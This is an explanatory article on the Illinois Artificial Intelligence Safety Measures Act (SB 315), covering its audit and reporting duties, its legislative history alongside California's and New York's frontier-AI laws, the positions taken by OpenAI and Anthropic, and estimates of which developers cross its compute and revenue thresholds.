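# The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)

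## What the Act regulates and where it came from

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, now Public Act 104-0538. The Act regulates the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Illinois is the third US state with such a law, after California and New York. The Act goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) singled out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

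The Act also requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a model helps to cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage). The developer must publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It must also file a disclosure statement, pay a share of the cost of administering the law, and leave certain employees free to report dangers. Smaller developers have only some of these duties. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the plan and the audit become compulsory a year later, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Some press reports wrongly give the later date for the whole law.

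### Models, compute and weights

The Act applies to frontier models, which are a kind of foundation model. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A spam filter is not a foundation model because it does only one job.

No one can directly measure how powerful a model is, so the three states use the amount of computation that went into making it. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its output. The training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. The Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform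 that many.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model without the restrictions the developer placed on its own service. The Act therefore treats the theft of weights as a matter of public safety as well as a commercial loss.

Training continues after the first long run. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of an earlier bill, defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights after its initial training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make such attempts more likely. The Act counts the operations used in these later stages towards the total. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model,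 though neither stage alone would exceed the threshold.

Computing power that a model uses while answering questions does not count, which makes the measure rough. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed that much recent progress had come from this kind of computing, and that the compute needed to build a model of a given ability was falling. They still regarded thresholds as necessary, and advised choosing one that fits the law's purpose and making it easy to change the number or even what is counted.

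### Safety frameworks, evaluations and audits

A safety framework is a developer's written set of protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. In it, the developer typically names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic's framework, described by Bommasani and colleagues, is one example. In early 2025 the company required a stricter tier of safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it could not rule out that the model met this threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

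Determining whether a model has reached such a threshold requires an evaluation, which tests, for example, whether the model can find flaws in software or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A compliance audit examines the company rather than the model. The auditor reviews the framework, records and internal controls to check whether the company met its legal duties and kept its own commitments.

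A company can pass the audit Illinois requires even if its model is dangerous. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, made this point in an interview for *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He said a developer could promise certain steps, carry them all out and have the auditor confirm it, and "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the audit relatively modest but considered that a strength, because experts still disagree about how to measure safety.

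### From a vetoed bill to "trust but verify"

The first serious attempt at a state law of this kind was California's SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before they began training, assess their models' risks, and build in the ability to shut a model down, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's text also prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. It required a yearly third-party compliance audit starting in 2026, so the idea of an audit is at least two years older than the Illinois law. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin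 Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security." He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He remained open to regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence.

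The objection about size probably doesn't fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a very high compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. But the duties themselves had changed. SB 1047 would have blocked some releases and created liability for harm, while SB 53 requires developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk and to act accordingly.

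The expert report that Newsom had requested in the month of the veto came between the two bills. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead it. Bommasani and colleagues published the final version on June 17, 2025, and endorsed no particular bill. They started from a dilemma in an international scientific report on AI safety: a government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. They therefore favoured rules that produce evidence.

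The report called this approach "trust but verify". It held that governments should draw on what developers disclose, because developers know their own technology best, but that outsiders must be able to check the claims. As precedent, it cited tobacco and oil companies, which had held research on the harms of their products that the public did not fully see. Independent assessment, it argued, could have brought that research out sooner. The report stated that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It also cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which the average score was 47 percent for openness about risks, 31 percent for openness about measures against those risks, and 15 percent for openness about the effects of models in use.

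From this they derived a package that resembles an outline of the laws that followed: published information on safety practices, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. In response to critics who call disclosure an empty exercise, they conceded that transparency alone doesn't guarantee accountability or redress, and said it therefore needs verification as well. When they wrote, legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that included yearly third-party audits.

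### Voluntary promises and an absent Congress

By then the leading companies had their own safety frameworks, but California's legislature still saw a need for a law. It said in the findings of SB 53 (2025) that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature adopted almost the same wording. The promises also vary in quality. The NYU Stern Center quoted one framework in which the company says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could never find the company in breach of that sentence, because it doesn't commit the company to doing anything.

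A statute changes the legal force of these documents more than their content. A company can abandon a voluntary framework without legal consequences, but under all three state laws, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty. The developer still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, and the risk of a penalty gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

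The states also acted because Congress had not. President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same figure of 10^26 operations, had covered foundation models, but his successor rescinded it. When Pritzker signed the Act, Congress still had not passed a statute on frontier models. He said at the ceremony that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and blamed special interests for their failure. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois Senate, said the state was not willing to wait. Illinois lawmakers hoped to fill the gap through the states' combined share of the market. They estimated, Dougherty reported, that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the US market for AI. A developer is unlikely to build one model for those three states and another for the rest, so matching laws in the three could work as a national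 standard.

### The two templates

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener authored both bills. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours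 if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not require audits, but it protects employees who work on these risks and report them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the law's findings, the legislature partly conceded Newsom's earlier objection, stating that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

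New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as the law firm Cooley described in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and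 pay for that office's work. The office can also write further rules. Earlier versions of the bill included a third-party audit and protection for employees who flag risks, but lawmakers removed both, as MultiState reported in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Dougherty's article states that New York requires a one-time audit, but the amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not.

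Illinois assembled most of its Act from these two texts:

- From both laws: the main definitions, the safety framework, the transparency report, the summaries on internal use, incident reporting, the ban on misleading statements about risk, and civil penalties that only the attorney general can pursue in court.
- From SB 53: the protections for covered employees.
- From the RAISE Act: the 72-hour deadline, the disclosure statement with its fees, and the higher penalty for repeat violations.
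- New in Illinois: the yearly independent audit, risk summaries in machine-readable form, and incident reports that go to the attorney general as well as to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

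## How the bill passed, and why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

Most of the Act's wording came from California and New York, but Illinois legislators had been introducing bills since early 2025. Five would have placed duties on developers. A sixth, SB 3444, would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, and OpenAI supported it in April 2026. A month later, OpenAI disavowed that protection and endorsed SB 315, a much stricter bill that requires an audit. Anthropic, which had opposed SB 3444, also endorsed SB 315.

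### The earlier Illinois bills

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, introduced the earliest of these bills, HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). It applied to any developer, regardless of revenue, that had used at least $100 million worth of computing power to train a foundation model. The developer would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The proposal for a yearly audit reached the Illinois legislature in February 2025, more than a year before SB 315 dealt with AI.

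Didech's audit was more demanding than the enacted one in one respect. The auditor had to identify any passage in the protocol that was too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. Under that rule, vague promises like the one the NYU Stern Center quoted would probably have appeared in the auditor's published report.

HB 3506 also listed factors for a court to weigh when deciding whether a developer had been negligent, meaning that it had caused harm by failing to take reasonable care: the quality of the protocol, how well the developer followed it, how the developer's handling of risk compared with that of other developers, how responsibly it had informed the public, and whether the benefit to society outweighed the risk. The bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop activities that posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm.

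California's law, SB 53, was in force by early 2026, and the next Illinois bills borrowed heavily from it. On February 3 Senator Edly-Allen introduced SB 3312, which already had the title Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It was close to a copy of SB 53 with Illinois agencies in place of Californian ones, but a clause on equivalent federal rules still mentioned incident reports "to the State of California". Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's HB 4799 contained the same error and also used California's title, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Her bill required incident reports to go to the attorney general, while Edly-Allen's required them to go to the Agency.

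Neither bill required an audit. Both would have had the state's technology department recommend yearly updates to the definitions and set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably at the University of Illinois. *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), the legislature's status page for SB 3312, shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after passing SB 315.

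Didech tried a broader approach in HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which had a Senate counterpart of the same title, SB 3261. It covered developers of frontier models, as well as companies with at least $25 million in revenue that ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users and a foreseeable audience of minors. These companies would have had to publish a child protection plan and report within 15 days any death or injury of a minor caused by the chatbot's behaviour.

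HB 4705 was stricter on catastrophic risk than any of the three state laws. It would have barred large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, even if no one was injured. The yearly auditor would have had to judge whether the developer's redactions were reasonable and whether its public statements might be false or misleading.

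The audit in SB 315 has forerunners in Didech's bills, but the title, the definitions and most of the framework section match SB 3312. SB 315 has neither the chatbot duties nor the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. The news site Transformer, in a passage reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), described SB 315 as a bill first introduced in February as SB 3261, which is only partly right as an account of the text.

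### SB 3444 and its liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on February 4. Its main provision limited developers' liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from a model either helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

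Victims who sue for negligence don't normally have to prove that a company meant to hurt them or knowingly ran the risk. Under SB 3444 they would have had to. A developer would have owed nothing for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided that it met three conditions:

- It had published a safety protocol.
- It had followed the protocol before releasing the model.
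- It had published a transparency report at release.

The developer would have kept its protection despite lapses after the release. The threshold also meant, perversely, that victims could still have sued a careless developer for negligence if its model helped to injure 99 people, but not if it helped to injure 100.

A developer that had written a similar protocol could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety and security requirements, signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models, or complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The documents that California already required might therefore have been enough to secure immunity in Illinois. The law would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

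The bill required no audits or incident reporting and gave employees no protection. Apart from banning false certifications, it imposed almost no obligations on developers. They had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the shield. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", in a remark that Miller quoted from Transformer.

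### How SB 315 got its text

Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 on January 24, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* records that the bill originally made only a technical change to the short title of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, a consumer lending law. A Senate committee approved this version 11–0 that March, and the bill then went unused for a year.

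Illinois legislators call such a placeholder a shell bill. The state constitution requires each chamber to read every bill on three different days. Late in a session, legislators can save time by replacing the contents of a bill that has already had its first readings, then voting on the new text within days. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a tracking service's log of the bill, the Senate revived SB 315 on May 7, 2026, Edly-Allen filed the first AI text on May 11, and the Senate passed the bill on May 21. Edly-Allen presented it as part of a package of eight AI bills.

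Her first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced the lending provision with a complete AI law. It kept most of SB 3312 but left out ILCompute and the technology department's yearly review. It added the audit, machine-readable risk summaries and protections for covered employees, and shortened the deadline for incident reports. It also preserved people's existing legal rights and remedies, the opposite of what SB 3444 proposed.

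| Bill | Sponsor | Yearly audit | Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 | Didech | Yes | None | $1 million |
| SB 3312 | Edly-Allen | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| HB 4799 | Du Buclet | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| HB 4705 | Didech | Yes | 15 days | $1 million per violation; $50,000 for chatbot providers |
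| SB 3444 | Cunningham | No | None | None |
| SB 315, first AI text | Edly-Allen | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under this first text, audits would begin on January 1, 2027, and the only instruction for conducting them was to follow "best practices". At a May 13 committee hearing, Senate Republican leader John Curran objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The committee still approved the amendment 13–0.

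Edly-Allen filed the second amendment on May 19. It again replaced the whole text, and it made most of the changes that separate the final Act from the first draft:

- It moved the start of the audit to January 1, 2028, and gave the safety framework the same starting date. Other duties still begin in 2027.
- It required auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. It barred any financial interest between auditor and developer, and any payment that depends on the result.
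- It let developers restrict how auditors handle confidential material, for example by making them read it on the premises or limiting their notes.
- It asked auditors to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" and to describe "material deviations". The first text had asked for any instance of noncompliance they identified.
- It allowed developers to withhold trade secrets and other sensitive matter from the audit report they give the state. Under the first text they could withhold only what federal law required.
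- It added the disclosure statement and the fees.
- It widened the role of federal law. A developer that follows a suitable federal standard can satisfy the entire Act that way, where the first text covered only incident reporting, but the federal standard must also require equivalent audits.

Schweikert reported that the Agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for or recommended the changes, but did not specify who requested which. The rules on competence and independence address Curran's complaint, which suggests that Senate Republicans asked for them. Anthropic had an interest in the limits on auditors' notes and the wider redactions because they protect developers' secrets, but it may not have requested them.

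The last two amendments only deleted text. The third, filed on May 20, removed a sentence that would have stopped home-rule units (cities and counties with broad powers of self-government) from regulating disclosures about AI in commercial messages to consumers. The second amendment had added that limit a day earlier.

The fourth amendment, filed on the day of the Senate vote, removed two sentences about modified models. Under those sentences, if an unrelated company modified a developer's model, the original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of the modified version, and the unrelated company would have counted only if it met the definition itself. The text the Senate passed has only the general definition of a frontier developer, which does not expressly divide responsibility between the two companies.

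### The opponents and the sponsors' reply

The technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill in committee. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said on May 20 that the bill would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without established national standards, Schweikert reported. Three other technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill. Such groups generally argue that differing state AI laws raise costs and slow innovation, and that Congress should set a single national standard instead.

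Jeremy Kudon, speaking for the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected more specifically to the audit. He told Schweikert that it was expensive for companies with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on compliance. He also complained that it broke with the principle, set out at the start by supporters of these laws, that three states would follow the same framework in the first year.

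His point about uniformity is accurate, since neither California nor New York requires an audit. His point about startups is weaker, because only large frontier developers must hire an auditor, and a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers. But Kudon argued that as AI spreads, half a billion dollars "is actually not that much money", and that smaller companies building on powerful open models might fall within the definition of a frontier developer. The fourth amendment did not expressly answer that question about modified models.

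Supporters replied that the duties were modest and the danger was already visible. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen said the bill was meant to weigh AI's promise against the harm it could do, not to stop innovation. In the same statement, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said other high-impact industries already met this basic standard of accountability. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified to the committee that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

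Some people outside the legislature thought the bill required too little. In a statement to Schweikert, Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a positive development but a low baseline. He thought lawmakers had made a practical choice to settle for what they believed could pass. He worried that these standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm" instead of leading to stronger ones.

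### The votes

The Senate Executive Committee backed the bill's second amendment 13–0 on May 20. Curran and Cunningham both voted yes, according to the roll call, *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). The full Senate adopted all four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill 52–5 the same day.

LegiScan gives only a total for the five votes against, and Schweikert's account doesn't explain them. The votes don't appear to reflect a party line. Curran became a co-sponsor of the bill after the vote, and seven other Republican senators also co-sponsored it. Cunningham, whose SB 3444 had offered developers a shield, joined as a chief co-sponsor on May 27.

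House members disagreed only over procedure. On May 25 they voted 66–29 to suspend a House rule to allow a hearing the next morning. The Executive Committee then approved the bill 12–0 (*House Committee Roll Call*, 2026), and the full House passed it 110–0 on May 27. The Democratic speaker, Emanuel "Chris" Welch, and the Republican leader, Tony McCombie, signed on as sponsors that day. Didech filed a motion to reconsider the vote and withdrew it two days later, and the log marks the bill as having passed both houses on May 29. The Senate did not need to vote again because the House had made no amendments.

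### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444 in April, and its support provoked an outcry. In the week of the first hearing on SB 315, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer gave the Senate written testimony that tried to separate OpenAI's support for SB 3444 from the bill's best-known provision. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote, in a passage that Miller reproduced from Transformer. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and could help align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement.

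This explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill offered developers immunity, and almost all of its other provisions set the conditions for obtaining it. Without the immunity, developers would have had no reason to meet those conditions. OpenAI may well have valued the common standard more than the immunity, but it testified for a bill whose main legal effect was to grant immunity.

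By May 15 OpenAI had endorsed SB 315. Its representatives again argued for a common standard when they testified for the bill. According to Schweikert, OpenAI wanted the states to converge on rules for the "most capable" models and the worst potential harms, which would leave smaller companies free to grow and innovate. Niedermeyer had given the same goal for SB 3444, but this time the bill included penalties and an outside audit.

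Anthropic was more consistent. It opposed SB 3444, endorsed SB 315 by mid-May and testified for it, while also seeking changes to the text. It told Politico that it wants later state bills to go further, but that commits it to little until there is a specific bill to support or oppose. Its support for SB 315's audit requirement is better evidence of its position, because New York legislators had removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after industry opposition, according to a Transformer passage quoted by Miller.

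### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation for the companies' support is that the Act requires little that they weren't already doing. Both companies had safety frameworks before any state required them, and the California and New York laws already contain most of the Act's other duties. The audit is the main new burden for a company that complies with both laws, and existing practice doesn't explain why the companies accepted it.

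The changes to the audit in May don't fully explain the companies' support either. The second amendment gave developers an extra year and more control over confidential material, which surely made the bill easier to support. But Transformer had already reported both endorsements by May 15, four days before Edly-Allen filed that amendment. The version they had endorsed still required audits from January 2027 and gave the state almost unrestricted access to the results. The companies may have expected concessions, and Anthropic was among those asking for changes.

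OpenAI says it supported the bill because it hopes matching state laws will serve as a model for Congress and lead to a common national standard. Schweikert reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers in the same direction. This motive also fits the company's support for two bills that otherwise had little in common. But Kudon's objection shows that this explanation is incomplete. If OpenAI had wanted only uniformity, it should have asked Illinois to drop the audit and copy California.

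A more cynical theory is that large companies welcome regulation because it costs their rivals more. Compliance has fixed costs, which would weigh more on a developer with $600 million in revenue than on one with many billions. But the Act exempts smaller companies from its most expensive duties, and the other large developers, such as Meta, can afford to comply. Kudon's argument is evidence that some small companies fear the cost, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic supported the bill for that reason, and neither company's known statements suggest it.

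Public pressure is a good explanation for OpenAI's change of position on liability. The company supported SB 3444 in April, and critics attacked the bill's liability shield. In May, OpenAI disowned the shield in writing and endorsed a stricter bill backed by AI safety organisations, which Transformer described as backtracking. The sequence doesn't prove the motive, but Niedermeyer responded directly to the criticism in testimony. Public pressure can't explain Anthropic's support, since Anthropic had opposed the shield from the start.

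The other bills before the legislature may also have influenced the companies. SB 3261 and HB 4705 would have banned unreasonably risky releases and regulated popular chatbots used by minors, and OpenAI runs one of the most popular chatbots in the world. SB 315 was a milder way than those bills for Illinois to get an audit. That lends some support to Iwry's concern about modest standards becoming permanent, but there is no direct evidence that either company chose SB 315 to prevent a stricter law.

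## Which developers, models and risks are covered, and from when

The Act applies to non-government developers that train, or start to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties, including the safety framework and the audit, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act regulates very few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed it.

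### The tests in order

The model must be a foundation model, so the Act doesn't cover one that only forecasts the weather, however large it is. This requirement has little effect at present. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, looked in 2025 for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are harder to classify because they produce only one kind of output but can depict almost anything.

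Training must also take more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", meaning calculations on whole numbers or decimals. The Act counts every operation equally, so a developer can't lower its total by using less precise arithmetic. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't expressly include failed experiments or, when a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers (distillation), the computing used to train the larger model. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), but the Illinois Act has no such clause.

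The developer can be an individual, a company or any other non-governmental group, such as a private university. The Act therefore doesn't cover federal agencies. A developer qualifies as soon as it starts a training run of this size, which may be months before it has a model to release.

Only one provision of the Act requires a connection with Illinois. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), treated this phrase as a condition for the whole law, but the sections on frameworks, reports, audits and incidents contain no such words. A court would probably still want some link to Illinois before enforcing them. The question hardly matters for a company that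 offers its model nationwide, and therefore in Illinois, but it could matter for one that trains a model in Texas and uses it only there.

The revenue test counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, from any business or country. Affiliates are anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone who shares a controlling owner with it. If a large retailer owned a small AI laboratory that had never sold anything, the laboratory would still meet the revenue test. California's SB 53 uses the same $500 million threshold. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added a revenue test to that bill to avoid overburdening startups, and first set it at $100 million.

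A company's status can change every January 1 because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. For example, a frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. It needs a safety framework immediately, but the audit duty begins 90 days later.

### A worked example

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active ones.

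Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The model falls 4 percent short of the threshold. If the developer then spends 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Training on another 2 trillion tokens at the start would have had the same effect.

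The Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts, a procedure scores them, and the model is then adjusted. The natural reading of those words covers the computing used to produce the attempts as well as to adjust the model, even though producing attempts resembles ordinary use, which doesn't count.

### Who crosses the thresholds in late 2026

Only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI prefers to work from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. When developers don't disclose enough for that, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

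xAI is the clearest case. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 operations, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 4 followed at about 5 × 10^26 and was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's key figures in September 2026.

Anthropic probably crossed the 10^26 compute threshold in 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that Anthropic told him early that year that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4, released that May, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, though it labels the figure speculative.

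Estimates for OpenAI's models conflict. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. But in October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above it. An error as large as the one Epoch AI found in its benchmark method could explain the difference.

Compute estimates for newer models are scarce. A table from Epoch AI that runs to June 2026 gives no figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) guessed from the available hardware that Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly GPT-5.5, used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. Even if this guess were ten times too high, the models would still exceed the threshold.

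The companies have the hardware. Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a tenth of them could complete 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Google and Meta are among the five companies that together hold about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power.

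| Developer | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? | Over $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, counting SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26; Mythos 5: 1.3 × 10^27 by Nesov's guess | Almost certainly | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10^25; no firm figure for later models | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Google | No figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost certainly | Yes, counting Alphabet |
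| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25; no figure for Muse Spark | Probably | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 | Not on known figures | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10^24 | Not on known figures | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 | Not on known figures | Unclear |

Four companies therefore appear to be large frontier developers, and Meta is probably a fifth. Better information should be available in 2027, because the Agency must publish a list of the developers that file disclosure statements. The list needn't include their models or compute.

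The Act doesn't cover all of a large frontier developer's models. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-5 isn't a frontier model and OpenAI could have released it without a transparency report.

None of these estimates identifies a company that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, though one could easily appear. On the same assumption about H100s, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded startup could spend that before earning any revenue, and it would not need a framework or an audit.

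### Hard cases

The Act doesn't settle what happens when one company fine-tunes another's open model. Suppose a developer trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and a bank then adapts the model to its own work using a tiny fraction of that compute. The compute total includes the original training run, so the adapted model is a frontier model. The bank could count as its developer because it carried out the last stage of training. If the bank has more than $500 million in revenue, as banks often do, it might then need a safety framework and a yearly audit.

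A narrower reading is more sensible. The Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which suggests that the developer must use that much computing power itself. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise describes the law as aimed at developers of advanced models, not at typical users or companies that deploy AI tools. But the Senate's fourth amendment deleted the sentences that would have expressly protected the bank. The problem is largely hypothetical for now, because the largest open model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

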